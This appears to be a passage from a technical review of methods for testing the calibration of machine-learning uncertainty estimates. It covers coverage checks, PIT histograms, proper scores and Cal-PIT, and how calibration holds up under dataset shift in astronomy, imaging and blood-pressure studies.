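The argument for LVD rests mainly on its theoretical guarantee of local validity, which Tame-Narvaez and colleagues describe as approximate coverage for each input. None of their three measures tests for the coverage among groups of similar galaxies that local validity requires.

LVD's measured gains over the simpler locally weighted method are small. Its narrowest intervals were at most 3% narrower for four properties and 6% narrower for metallicity, and the version that produced them varied by property. For metallicity, LVD on the hidden layer also gave ten galaxies infinite intervals, so the average width of 1.695 must exclude them. An infinite interval can be a useful warning that a galaxy has too few similar calibration cases, but it should be counted separately when methods are ranked by width.

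### What the intervals cover

All of these figures measure coverage of the PROVABGS labels, which are estimates and, as Tame-Narvaez and colleagues acknowledge, may differ from the true physical values. If the errors in the labels were independent of the network's inputs, the intervals would tend to be too wide for the true values. But the fits that produce the labels use much of the same light that AION-1 receives, so the network can learn to reproduce their errors. A network that copied the fits perfectly could produce zero-width intervals with 100% coverage of the labels, even though every fit was uncertain. Intervals for the true properties would also have to include the uncertainty of the fits.

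The test galaxies came from the same catalogue as the calibration galaxies, with no deliberate shift between them, so coverage near 90% is expected under the conformal guarantee. Tame-Narvaez and colleagues recommend conformal methods for astronomy partly because simulations and real data often differ, but such a difference breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires.

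## Checking calibration on labelled data

A calibration check compares stated probabilities with known answers, and the number of known answers limits which faults it can detect. Tame-Narvaez and colleagues measured coverage on 11,362 labelled galaxies. With only 50 galaxies, they could not have reliably distinguished intervals that cover 90% of cases from those that cover 82%.

### How many labelled cases a check needs

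The simplest check is to count how many true values lie inside the stated intervals. If the true coverage is $c$ and the $n$ test cases are independent, the measured coverage has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

For intervals that really do cover 90% of cases, this gives:

| Labelled cases | Standard error (points) | Range of about 95% of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 82–98% |
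| 100 | 3.0 | 84–96% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 88–92% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 89.4–90.6% |

A thousand test stars are therefore enough to measure overall coverage to about one percentage point. But if 5% of them are faint, the coverage estimate for faint stars is based on only 50 cases. A standard test at the 5% significance level needs about 320 cases from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its coverage from 90% to 85%. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random test set would need about 16,000 cases to include that many.

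Checking many small groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups of 50 cases each, a perfectly calibrated model has a 39% chance of showing coverage of 80% or less in at least one group. Choosing the groups before looking at the results and correcting for the number of groups reduces this risk.

The formula fails when cases depend on each other. *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map* (Dey, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates the strength of simulated tropical storms from 24-hour records that start 30 minutes apart. Records from one storm overlap heavily, so the paper's 8,000 calibration records provide far less information than 8,000 independent ones would. For data like these, the number of storms is a better guide to the precision than the number of records.

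### Coverage at several levels

Checking coverage at only one level can miss an error distribution with the wrong shape. Suppose a model assumes Gaussian errors, but the real errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. If the 90% intervals contain 90% of the true values, the 50% intervals contain 61% and the 99% intervals only 97.3%, so the 99% intervals miss nearly three times as often as expected.

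The remedy is to measure coverage at levels from 10% to 99% and plot it against the stated level. Points below the diagonal mean the intervals are too narrow, and points above it mean they are too wide. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for a network that infers parameters from simulated data, with 1,000 test cases for each of ten benchmark problems. Coverage was close to the stated levels on eight problems, but the network was slightly overconfident on one and clearly overconfident on another, in which many of the data values carry no information. With 1,000 cases, the standard error at the 50% level is 1.6 percentage points, so coverage that looks close could still be off by about 3 points.

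### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A classifier outputs probabilities instead of intervals. For a classifier that detects binary stars, a reliability diagram groups the test stars into bins by their predicted probability of being a binary. It plots the share of actual binaries in each bin against the average predicted probability. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random scatter.

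The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ stars, with an average stated probability $\bar p_b$ and an observed share $\bar y_b$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\big|.$$

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce this kind of gap between confidence and accuracy. With many classes, the usual calibration check uses only the probability of the predicted class, so it can miss errors in the probabilities of the other classes.

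The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a classifier gives half the stars a 60% chance of being binaries and the other half an 80% chance, while 70% of each half are binaries. A single bin from 50% to 100% gives an ECE of zero because the two errors cancel. Putting the 60% and 80% predictions in separate bins gives the correct value of 10 percentage points.

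Narrow bins inflate the ECE through chance. For 1,000 stars with correct probabilities near 70%, chance alone produces an ECE of about 4 points with ten equal bins and about 11 with a hundred. ECE values are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same bins and similar numbers of cases. To find out how much of an ECE is due to chance, developers can repeatedly draw artificial labels from the stated probabilities, recompute the ECE each time, and compare the real value with the results.

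### Reading a PIT histogram

For a continuous quantity, the probability integral transform (PIT) gives more detail than coverage. For each test case, evaluate the predicted cumulative distribution at the true value, $\hat F(y \mid x)$, then plot a histogram of the results. Its shape points to the kind of fault:

| Shape | Most common cause |
|---|---|
| Flat | Marginal calibration |
| High at both ends | Distributions too narrow |
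| High in the middle | Distributions too wide |
| Rising from left to right | Predictions too low |
| Falling from left to right | Predictions too high |
| Spikes in the first and last bins only | True values in places where the model put almost no probability |

With 1,000 cases in 20 bins, each bin should hold about 50, with a standard deviation of 7. Bins with 40 or 60 cases are therefore no cause for concern.

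Coverage alone could not distinguish the Gaussian model with understated errors (73%) from the biased one (74%), but the PIT histogram is high at both ends for the first model and at only one end for the second.

But different errors can give the histogram almost the same shape. Suppose the predictions are one standard deviation too high for half the stars and one too low for the other half. The lowest and highest twentieths of the histogram then each hold 13% of the values, almost the same as the 14% they would hold if errors were 50% larger than stated. Widening all the intervals would restore average coverage, but recentring the predictions for each half would be a better repair.

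### Checking samples and several parameters at once

Many models for simulated data output samples from a posterior distribution instead of a formula for it. Simulation-based calibration (SBC), the rank test that Hough and Bloom used for their binaries, adapts the PIT to this case:

1. Draw true parameters from the prior and simulate a measurement.
2. Draw 99 samples from the model's posterior for that measurement.
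3. For one parameter, count the samples below the true value. This gives a rank from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat for many simulated measurements and plot the ranks.

Departures from a flat plot have the same shapes as in a PIT histogram. Thiele explains the logic with a guessing game in which someone hides the true parameters among the samples. If the posterior is calibrated, no strategy can pick them out more often than chance.

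SBC tests one parameter at a time, so it can miss errors in how parameters vary together. Suppose two parameters each have a marginal posterior of $N(0,1)$ and their correlation is 0.9. If the model gets both marginals right but treats the parameters as independent, both rank histograms will be flat, but the model's 90% interval for the sum of the parameters will cover only 77% of the true values. Ranking the samples by the sum would reveal the error, but the analyst has to think of checking it.

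Two coverage tests check all the parameters together. The highest-density test computes the share of posterior samples that have a higher density than the true parameters. Across test cases, this share should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the example, the model's 50% region contains 59% of the true values and its 90% region contains 88%, so the fault is easier to detect at the 50% level.

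TARP ("tests of accuracy with random points") needs only posterior samples. For each test case, it picks a random reference point in parameter space and computes the share of posterior samples that lie closer to that point than the true parameters do. This share should also be uniformly distributed across test cases. Because TARP depends on distances, Thiele advises putting the parameters on sensible scales so that a parameter with large numerical values does not dominate the distance.

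A network that returns the prior for every measurement passes SBC and the highest-density test. It also passes TARP if the reference points are independent of the measurement, because the true parameters are then another draw from the same distribution as the network's samples. TARP can detect such a network when the reference points are chosen using the measurement.

All three tests need simulations with the same prior as the training set, so they do not suit networks trained on a range of simulations narrowed around one observation. Like any test on held-out simulations, they also miss errors in the simulator.

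### A model that ignores the data and passes

Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory* that a useless model can do well on marginal checks. In preparation for the observatory's sky survey, they compared programs that estimate a galaxy's redshift from its brightness in six colour bands. Eleven real programs had access to 44,404 simulated training galaxies or a full set of template spectra, and predicted the redshifts of 399,356 more galaxies from the same population. A twelfth entry, a control called trainZ, ignored the brightnesses and gave every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set.

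The PIT values of trainZ must be uniform. A galaxy with true redshift $z$ gets the value $F(z)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of redshifts in the population. A tenth of the galaxies lie below the population's 10% point, a fifth below its 20% point, and so on. As expected, trainZ beat every real program on the measures based on the PIT. Its share of PIT values below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 was 0.02%, the ideal value.

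To expose trainZ, Schmidt and colleagues used the conditional density estimation (CDE) loss, which measures the squared difference between the predicted density $\hat f(z \mid x)$ and the true one. Nobody knows the true density, but the loss can be estimated up to a constant from $n$ test galaxies:

$$\hat L = \frac1n\sum_i \int \hat f(z \mid x_i)^2\,dz \;-\; \frac2n\sum_i \hat f(z_i \mid x_i).$$

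The second term rewards a high density at the true redshift, and the first penalizes narrow peaks, which are costly when they miss. Lower values are better. The results for trainZ and five of the real programs were:

| Program | PIT histogram | Extreme PIT values (ideal 0.02%) | CDE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexZBoost | Close to flat | 2.02% | −10.60 |
| CMNN | Too wide, predictions too low | 0.34% | −10.43 |
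| ANNz2 | Close to flat | 2.65% | −6.88 |
| METAPhoR | Too narrow | 2.29% | −6.28 |
| LePhare | Many extreme values | 4.86% | −1.66 |
| trainZ | Flat | 0.02% | −0.83 |

For a calibrated Gaussian forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is $-0.28/\sigma$. The best program's loss therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.027 in redshift, and trainZ's to 0.34.

Schmidt and colleagues expect a good CDE loss to imply good results on the other measures. CMNN is a partial exception, with the second-best loss but a visibly uneven PIT histogram. Some programs also had an advantage on particular measures. FlexZBoost's developers designed it to minimize the CDE loss, and ANNz2's training favours uniform PIT values.

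Summaries of the PIT histogram can also mislead. The Anderson–Darling statistic gives extra weight to the tails, but Schmidt and colleagues left out PIT values below 0.01 and above 0.99 to keep it numerically stable. With those values excluded, LePhare and METAPhoR scored well, although their extreme PIT values were more than a hundred times as common as they should be.

A fault can also come from outside the program. BPZ, which compares a galaxy's colours with template spectra, showed little sign of overly narrow distributions in this comparison, where the simulated brightnesses had errors of known size. But *DeepDISC-photoz* (2024) measured brightnesses from simulated images and found BPZ's distributions clearly too narrow. One explanation it suggests is that the error bars on those brightnesses were too small.

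Like trainZ, a multimodal model can have a flat PIT histogram without using all its measurements. Engel, Narayan and Byler (2024), in *Preliminary Report on Mantis Shrimp*, estimated redshifts from ultraviolet, optical and infrared images. The typical scaled error was 0.0244 with all three, 0.0250 without the ultraviolet and 0.0342 with optical images alone. Each version could be perfectly calibrated, with distributions as wide as its data require.

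### Scores that reward information

Like the CDE loss, other proper scoring rules penalize a model for ignoring useful data. The most common ones, all written so that lower is better, are:

| Score | Value for one case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | $-\log q(y \mid x)$ | A few very surprising cases can dominate the average |
| Brier score, for two classes | $(p-y)^2$, with $y$ equal to 0 or 1 | Hardly reacts to errors in small probabilities |
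| CRPS | $\int \big[F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big]^2\,dt$ | Tolerates narrow distributions more than wide ones |

Here $q$ is the predicted density, $p$ the stated probability of the class labelled 1, and $F$ the predicted cumulative distribution.

Thiele shows that the expected log score splits into two parts. One is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. The other is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the same for every model. The difference between two models' log scores on the same cases therefore estimates the difference between their average divergences, but a single log score does not show whether a model is calibrated.

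The Brier score is a poor guide to rare classes. If 1% of objects belong to a class and a model gives each object a 0.1% chance of belonging to it, the model's Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had given each object the correct 1% chance, while its log score is 25% worse.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same units as the predicted quantity and equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value. *Enhancing Photometric Redshift Estimation for LSST with a Hybrid LSTM-Mixture Density Network* (2026) uses it alongside the PIT and notes that it assesses calibration and sharpness together. Gneiting and colleagues' two forecasters both have flat PIT histograms, but the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the one who uses the daily information and 0.80 for the one who ignores it.

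Log score and CRPS can rank two imperfect models differently. If errors are Gaussian, stating half the correct standard deviation raises the CRPS by 8%, while stating twice the correct value raises it by 16%. The log score instead penalizes understating the uncertainty more, as in the Ariel challenge. It also penalizes distant misses more heavily. For a forecast of $N(0,1)$, moving the true value from 5 to 10 raises the log score from 13 to 51 but the CRPS only from 4.4 to 9.4. Someone who cares most about avoiding overconfidence should therefore not choose a model by CRPS alone.

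### Learning how calibration varies with the input

A good score shows that a model uses its inputs, but not where its probabilities are wrong. Dividing the test set into groups helps only if someone picks the right groups. Cal-PIT, the method of Dey, Zhao and colleagues, instead trains a second model to predict how the PIT varies with the input. A later version of their paper calls the approach LADaR, for "local amortized diagnostics and reshaping". It has four steps:

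1. Compute the PIT value of every case in a calibration set.
2. For each case, draw several random levels $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and record whether the PIT value is at or below each one.
3. Train a network to predict the answer from the input $x$ and the level $\gamma$, with the constraint that its output cannot fall as $\gamma$ rises. The output, $\hat r(\gamma; x)$, estimates the probability that the PIT is at most $\gamma$ for cases like $x$.
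4. For any input of interest, plot $\hat r(\gamma; x)$ against $\gamma$. A calibrated model gives the diagonal.

The curve can be interpreted like a PIT histogram, but for one kind of input. If $\hat r(0.05; x) = 0.14$, an estimated 14% of the true values for inputs like $x$ lie below the model's 5% point. To judge whether a departure from calibration could be due to chance, Dey, Zhao and colleagues replace the PIT values with random uniform numbers, retrain the network many times and compare the resulting curves with the original.

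The same network can correct the predictions:

$$\tilde F(y \mid x) = \hat r\big(\hat F(y \mid x);\, x\big).$$

In the example, the value that the model called its 5% point becomes the 14% point.

Dey, Zhao and colleagues applied this to trainZ, using the roughly 44,000 training galaxies from the redshift comparison as the calibration set. The local curves departed strongly from the diagonal, even though the overall PIT histogram was flat. The correction improved the CDE loss from −0.83 to −10.71, slightly better than FlexZBoost's −10.60. Some corrected distributions had two peaks, and the peaks matched the redshifts of training galaxies with similar colours.

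This result is better evidence that the second network predicts well than that recalibration helps. All the information about individual redshifts came from that network, which learned from the same labels as the competing programs. The lead over FlexZBoost is about 1%, and the paper gives no error bar for it.

Older methods apply one correction to every case, based on the overall PIT histogram. Such a correction would leave trainZ unchanged, because its histogram is already flat. In *Re-calibrating Photometric Redshift Probability Distributions Using Feature-space Regression*, Dey, Newman and colleagues (2021) compared a single correction with a local one on predictions from FlexZBoost. The single correction improved the local curves, and the local correction improved them further in most cases. The test galaxies differed slightly from the calibration set, and Dey and colleagues expect worse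 results under a large shift.

Cal-PIT also works only for continuous quantities, not for classes. It can reshape a distribution but cannot add probability where the original model had none. The correction also depends on how well the second network fits, and that network can smooth over a small region with few calibration cases. A curve on the diagonal there may only mean that the network had too little data to learn a departure from it.

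### Correcting cell by cell

With enough labels, a simpler correction can work without a second network. Hsieh (2026), in *DEmP2026*, estimates redshifts for a survey made with the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the Subaru telescope. The networks receive 77 measurements of each galaxy's brightness, colour and shape, along with random numbers that let them generate samples of possible redshifts. Their training loss compares two such samples, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, with the true value:

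$$\tfrac12\big(|\hat y_1-y|+|\hat y_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_2|.$$

Its expected value is the CRPS. The first part pulls the samples towards the truth, and the second keeps them from collapsing onto one value.

To correct the distributions, Hsieh first predicts one for each training galaxy using networks that were not trained on that galaxy. Hsieh then sorts the galaxies into 64 cells, using eight ranges of brightness and eight of predicted width. For every galaxy that falls in a given cell, Hsieh corrects the predicted distribution with the Cal-PIT formula, using the cell's measured cumulative distribution of PIT values as $\hat r$.

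On random test sets from the survey's two layers, the 68% intervals contained 67.3% of 64,627 reference redshifts in the deeper layer and 67.4% of 404,912 in the wider one. With that many cases, the shortfall is larger than chance would explain but too small to matter. Intervals from the original version of the program contained only 62% and 55%, though newer training data also contributed to the improvement.

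Coverage stayed between 66.7% and 68.1% in every range of brightness. That is encouraging but not surprising, because brightness is one of the two quantities that define the cells. Other groups did less well:

- **Low-precision reference redshifts:** coverage was about 60% in both layers, which Hsieh links to the larger errors of these references.
- **Quasars in the deeper layer:** coverage was 62% for 1,013 objects, four standard errors below the target.
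- **Redshifts above 3:** coverage was 35–55%. As Hsieh notes, this group is selected by its true values, so the figure alone does not prove a fault.

The method needs many labels. The deeper layer has about 9,000 training galaxies per cell on average. With only 1,000 labelled cases, 64 cells would hold about 16 each, and measured coverage at the 90% level would have a standard error of 7.5 points in each cell. Two or three broad groups would be better for a dataset of that size.

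### An order for the checks

Running the checks in this order exposes basic faults before the more expensive tests begin:

1. Settle the model, the groups of interest and the levels to report. Count the labelled cases in each group, and work out how large a fault the test could detect there.
2. Compare the model's proper score with that of a control like trainZ, and with models that lack one of the modalities. If the full model is no better than the control, calibration is beside the point.
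3. Plot the PIT histogram, the SBC ranks or the reliability diagram for the whole test set, and use the shape to look for a bias or a wrong width.
4. Measure coverage at each level that users will rely on, with its standard error.
5. If users need several parameters together, run the highest-density test or TARP, and rank the samples by any combination of parameters that matters.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in the chosen groups, defined by measurements available before the answer is known. With thousands of labelled cases, add a local diagnostic such as Cal-PIT to look for groups that nobody thought of.
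7. After any correction, repeat the checks on labelled cases that neither the model nor the correction has used.

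## What happens to calibration when the inputs change

A calibration check measures how well a model is calibrated on the population its labelled cases came from. When the inputs change, errors usually grow, and the model stays calibrated only if its predicted uncertainty grows to match. Standard corrections rarely achieve this because they estimate the relation between confidence and error on data from the original population, then apply it to all inputs.

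### Why a correction may not transfer

Suppose a classifier gives each star in a group a 95% chance of being a binary, and 81% of them are. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 corrects the 95% to 81%. A new survey then takes noisier spectra. The classifier still outputs 95% for a similar group, and temperature scaling still corrects this to 81%, but only 60% of these stars are binaries. The new survey needs a temperature of 7.3, which would also give 60% for the old survey, where 81% is correct. No single temperature works for both surveys, as with the multipliers for Ariel.

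Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues documented this problem in *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019), an early study that later work builds on. Lehmann and colleagues summarize it as showing that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even a moderate shift. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) that earlier studies found unreliable uncertainties with every type of method, including Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles.

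Ensembles have an advantage in principle, because networks trained from different starting points can disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. But disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members. Write the error of member $k$ as a shared part $b$ and an individual part $e_k$:

$$\hat y_k - y = b + e_k, \qquad \hat y_k - \bar y = e_k - \bar e,$$

where $\bar y$ is the ensemble's average prediction and $\bar e$ the average of the individual parts. The second expression does not contain $b$. If a new instrument makes every member overestimate by another 10 units, the ensemble's error grows by 10 units and its disagreement stays the same.

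### Natural shifts in eight image tasks

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a wide range of methods on changes that occur in practice:

| Images | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (two tasks) | 17 and 30 | Subtypes within each class |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining protocol |
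| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and share of disease |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Equipment, patients and share of disease |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location and frequency of species |
| Photographs of objects | 345 | Type of image and frequency of classes |

For each task, they trained six network architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained foundation models, or five for the medical tasks. They did this with each of five training losses, for a total of 420 models, and then compared ten ways of correcting the probabilities after training.

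The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, regardless of which correction was applied afterward. An additional test indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than the models' larger size. Ensembles of three models, drawn at random from those already trained, were also better calibrated than their individual members. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

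For a single model, the most effective correction was to add images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

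The texture photographs have no correct class, so fitting a temperature to them presumably lowers the model's confidence on every input. This would offset overconfidence under shift but cause underconfidence on familiar images. The results fit that explanation, because calibration on familiar images often got worse when calibration under shift improved. Label smoothing and entropy regularization, two training losses that discourage confident predictions, had a similar effect. Used together without any later correction, they gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but again often worsened calibration on familiar data.

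Lower confidence may also explain the results for ensembles. Averaging already reduces confidence when members disagree. If two members are each 90% confident in different classes, their average gives each class roughly 50%. Correcting the members before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while correcting the average worked better on familiar data for most tasks. Adding the texture images to an ensemble's calibration set often made its calibration worse on both kinds of data, perhaps because it reduced confidence too far.

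### Simulated cloud and sensor damage

Lehmann and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion for satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders, of which eight were pretrained on Earth-observation images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline with random filters. They froze the encoders' weights and trained only a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings.

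They then damaged the test images from four classification datasets in three ways, each with five grades of severity. Simulated cloud and its shadows covered between about 20% of the image and all of it. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector, and motion blur smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels. The table gives the average accuracy of all 16 encoders and the ECE of the two pretrained groups, in percentage points:

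| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, Earth-observation encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 66% | 17 | 7 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 33 | 19 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 40 | 24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 56 | 39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 15% | 69 | 43 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 8% | 74 | 55 |

Almost every model became overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, ECE averaged about 50 points across all 16 encoders. Nearly all of this was overconfidence, so average confidence must have been about 65%, about 20 points lower than on undamaged images. Accuracy had fallen by 69 points.

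Results on undamaged images were also a poor guide to which encoder would be best calibrated. In about 70% of encoder pairs, the one that was more accurate on undamaged images was still more accurate under grade-3 cloud. The better-calibrated encoder remained better calibrated in only 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but for all three kinds of damage, the rankings differed more from those on undamaged images as severity increased. Between grades 3 and 5 of cloud, the better-calibrated encoder remained better calibrated in 86% of pairs. Results at one severe grade are therefore a better guide to another than results on undamaged images are.

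The encoder Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on undamaged images (6.4 points) and the lowest under grade-3 cloud (9 points). Temperature scaling raised its ECE under cloud by 7 points, probably because Swin-Tiny was underconfident on undamaged images, which had kept it from being overconfident under cloud until temperature scaling removed the underconfidence.

### Three repairs that fell short

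Lehmann and colleagues tested temperature scaling, fitting each temperature to 400 undamaged images. Under grade-3 cloud, the average ECE of the Earth-observation encoders was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Scaling made calibration worse for 10 of the 16 encoders.

Each of their ensembles had five linear classifiers on top of one frozen encoder. At the same grade, the ensembles lowered the average ECE from about 33 points to about 30, but raised ECE for 4 of the 15 encoders tested this way. At grade 5, they raised it for 6. The ensemble members also used a different training algorithm from the single classifier, so averaging may not account for all of the difference.

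The third repair was a Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many functions that fit the training data. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on undamaged images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

The embeddings may explain the overconfidence. On a scale where 1 means the embeddings of clean and damaged images have the same geometry, the Earth-observation encoders averaged 0.82 and the general encoders 0.61. If damage barely moves an embedding, the classifier's confidence barely changes either, even when the information needed for a correct answer is gone. However, one encoder, Panopticon, scored 0.79 and still made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training procedure, so the choice of pretraining images may not be the cause.

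### Why abstention failed

A user could also try to avoid errors by discarding the least confident predictions. Lehmann and colleagues discarded the least confident tenth and measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. When only 15% of predictions are correct, discarding the least confident tenth can raise accuracy to 17% at most, even if every discarded prediction is wrong. When 84% are correct, the same step could raise accuracy to 93%.

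Lehmann and colleagues also used a measure that covers every possible share of discarded predictions. It is zero when confidence ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. For a random ranking, it is about $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy:

| Test images | Measured value | Random ranking at the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
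| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The random values are approximate because accuracy varied between encoders and datasets. They suggest that confidence was still informative at grade 3 but much less so at grade 5. Lehmann and colleagues' conclusion that abstention cannot remove the errors is therefore too strong for moderate damage, although removing them would require a user to discard far more than a tenth of the predictions.

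A fixed confidence threshold is riskier than a ranking. About 10% of predictions on the damaged images were wrong, had a confidence above 90% and came from embeddings that had moved more than usual. A 90% threshold would accept all of these errors.

### Do the two image studies conflict?

Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ensembles and foundation models, while Lehmann and colleagues find that ensembles cannot counteract the damage from distribution shift and that Earth-observation foundation models are especially overconfident. Most of this conflict comes from differences in the methods they tested and the comparisons they made.

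The ensembles were very different. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks, often with different architectures, which can extract different features from the same image. Lehmann and colleagues gave all five members of each ensemble the same embedding, so the members shared any error in it. The members were also likely to be very similar, because training a linear classifier is a convex problem, so different starting points lead towards the same solution. The result shows that five classifiers on one encoder add little, but it does not test an ensemble of five encoders.

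The findings on foundation models address different questions, because Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch, while Lehmann and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of pretraining. Lehmann and colleagues' closest equivalent to an untrained network, the encoder with random filters, had the highest ECE of all 16 under cloud and sensor noise, which agrees with the finding that pretraining helps. They also never fine-tuned an encoder. Fine-tuning might change how an embedding responds to damage, but these experiments don't show whether it would improve calibration under cloud.

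The effect on calibration also depends on how severe the shift is. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in location, sensor and date, in which accuracy fell by roughly 15–20%. Grade-3 motion blur had a similar effect, lowering accuracy from 84% to 66%, but grade-3 cloud removed about 60% of it. At full cloud cover, an image may contain so little information that the best possible prediction is close to the overall frequency of each class. The most extreme results therefore probably overstate the effect of an ordinary shift. Even so, grade-3 blur increased ECE fivefold for the Earth-observation encoders and roughly doubled it for the general encoders.

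An ensemble that lowers the ECE from 33 points to 30 is still far from calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues show that some methods beat others under shift, but they don't show that any method restores the calibration measured on familiar images. The evidence supports using separately trained, fine-tuned models where resources allow, then checking them on the kind of shift expected in use.

### Blood pressure on four external datasets

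In regression, a shift can make the stated uncertainty too large as well as too small. Moulaeifard and colleagues estimated blood pressure from photoplethysmography, the optical pulse signal many wearables record. They trained on 10-second recordings from 1,158 people in a hospital database, then tested on other people from that database and on four external datasets.

Their most reliable models were ensembles of five networks that each output a mean and a variance. The table gives results for systolic pressure, in mmHg. The interval score for nominal 95% intervals is the interval's width plus a penalty of about 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower is better. The last column gives the score after conformal prediction adjusted the widths using data from 45 people in the original database.

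| Test data | Average error | Stated standard deviation | Interval score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original database | 12.3 | 11.6 | 89 | 76 |
| BCG: 40 mostly healthy people in a laboratory | 12.8 | 12.6 | 92 | 78 |
| Sensors: intensive-care patients | 18.3 | 14.6 | 165 | 128 |
| UCI: 10,793 people from another hospital database | 19.1 | 15.6 | 173 | 136 |
| PPGBP: 218 people, 2.1-second recordings | 16.8 | 16.9 | 131 | 110 |

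On Sensors and UCI, the error rose by about half, but the stated uncertainty rose by only 26% and 35%, respectively. On PPGBP, the ensemble's uncertainty rose slightly faster than its error, while a single network's uncertainty rose by only 15% and its error by 51%. Combining separately trained networks also helped in the image study by Roschewitz and colleagues.

The conformal correction improved every score in the table but did not bring the larger ones back to their original level. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because even perfectly calibrated intervals must be wider when errors are larger. On UCI, if the score had grown in proportion to the error, it would have risen from 76 to about 118, but the actual score was 136.

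The same correction failed badly for an ensemble trained only on squared error. The correction relies on a fixed ratio between the members' disagreement and their error, and that ratio changed on PPGBP. On the original database, the members disagreed by about 3 mmHg while the average error was 12 mmHg, so the correction multiplied the disagreement by a large factor. On PPGBP, they disagreed by 25 mmHg before correction, perhaps because the recordings were so short. Applying the same factor raised the interval score from 126 to 576. Most of that score must be interval width, which implies 95% intervals more than 500 mmHg wide, far beyond the range of human blood pressure.

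Errors are sometimes smaller on an external dataset. Several models with dropout, for example, had smaller systolic errors on BCG than on the original database. BCG's blood pressure distribution was also the closest to that of the training data, although across all four datasets the distance between distributions did not fully predict the errors.

### Redshifts with a different kind of reference

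*Improving Generalization and Uncertainty Quantification of Photometric Redshift Models* (Soriano, Do and colleagues, 2026) changed both the galaxies and the source of the redshifts treated as true. One sample had 286,401 galaxies with precise redshifts from spectra. The other had 116,335 galaxies with less precise redshifts, derived from brightness in about 35 filters. These galaxies were typically nearly 60 times fainter than those in the first sample.

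They trained two types of network on each sample, using brightness in five bands as input. The plain networks output only a redshift, so conformal prediction supplied an interval with the same width for every galaxy in a narrow range of redshift. The Bayesian networks predicted an uncertainty for each galaxy, which conformal prediction then rescaled. The table gives the typical scaled error and the share of galaxies more than three stated standard deviations from the reference:

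| Network and training sample | Error, same sample | Error, other sample | Large misses, same sample | Large misses, other sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, spectra | 0.023 | 0.057 | 9.0% | 23.0% |
| Bayesian, spectra | 0.029 | 0.077 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Plain, many filters | 0.043 | 0.034 | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Bayesian, many filters | 0.058 | 0.036 | 2.3% | 12.7% |

The plain network trained on spectra had the same problem as a fixed correction. Its interval widths were based mostly on bright galaxies, so they didn't account for the larger errors on faint galaxies at the same redshift. The Bayesian network trained on the same data had an almost constant share of large misses even though its typical error more than doubled, so its stated uncertainty must have grown too.

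That network was still not calibrated on the other sample. Its average bias was 28 times as large, and its PIT histogram sloped downwards, a sign of overestimated redshifts. Its intervals were wide enough to contain most of the biased predictions, so counting large misses alone would not have revealed the problem.

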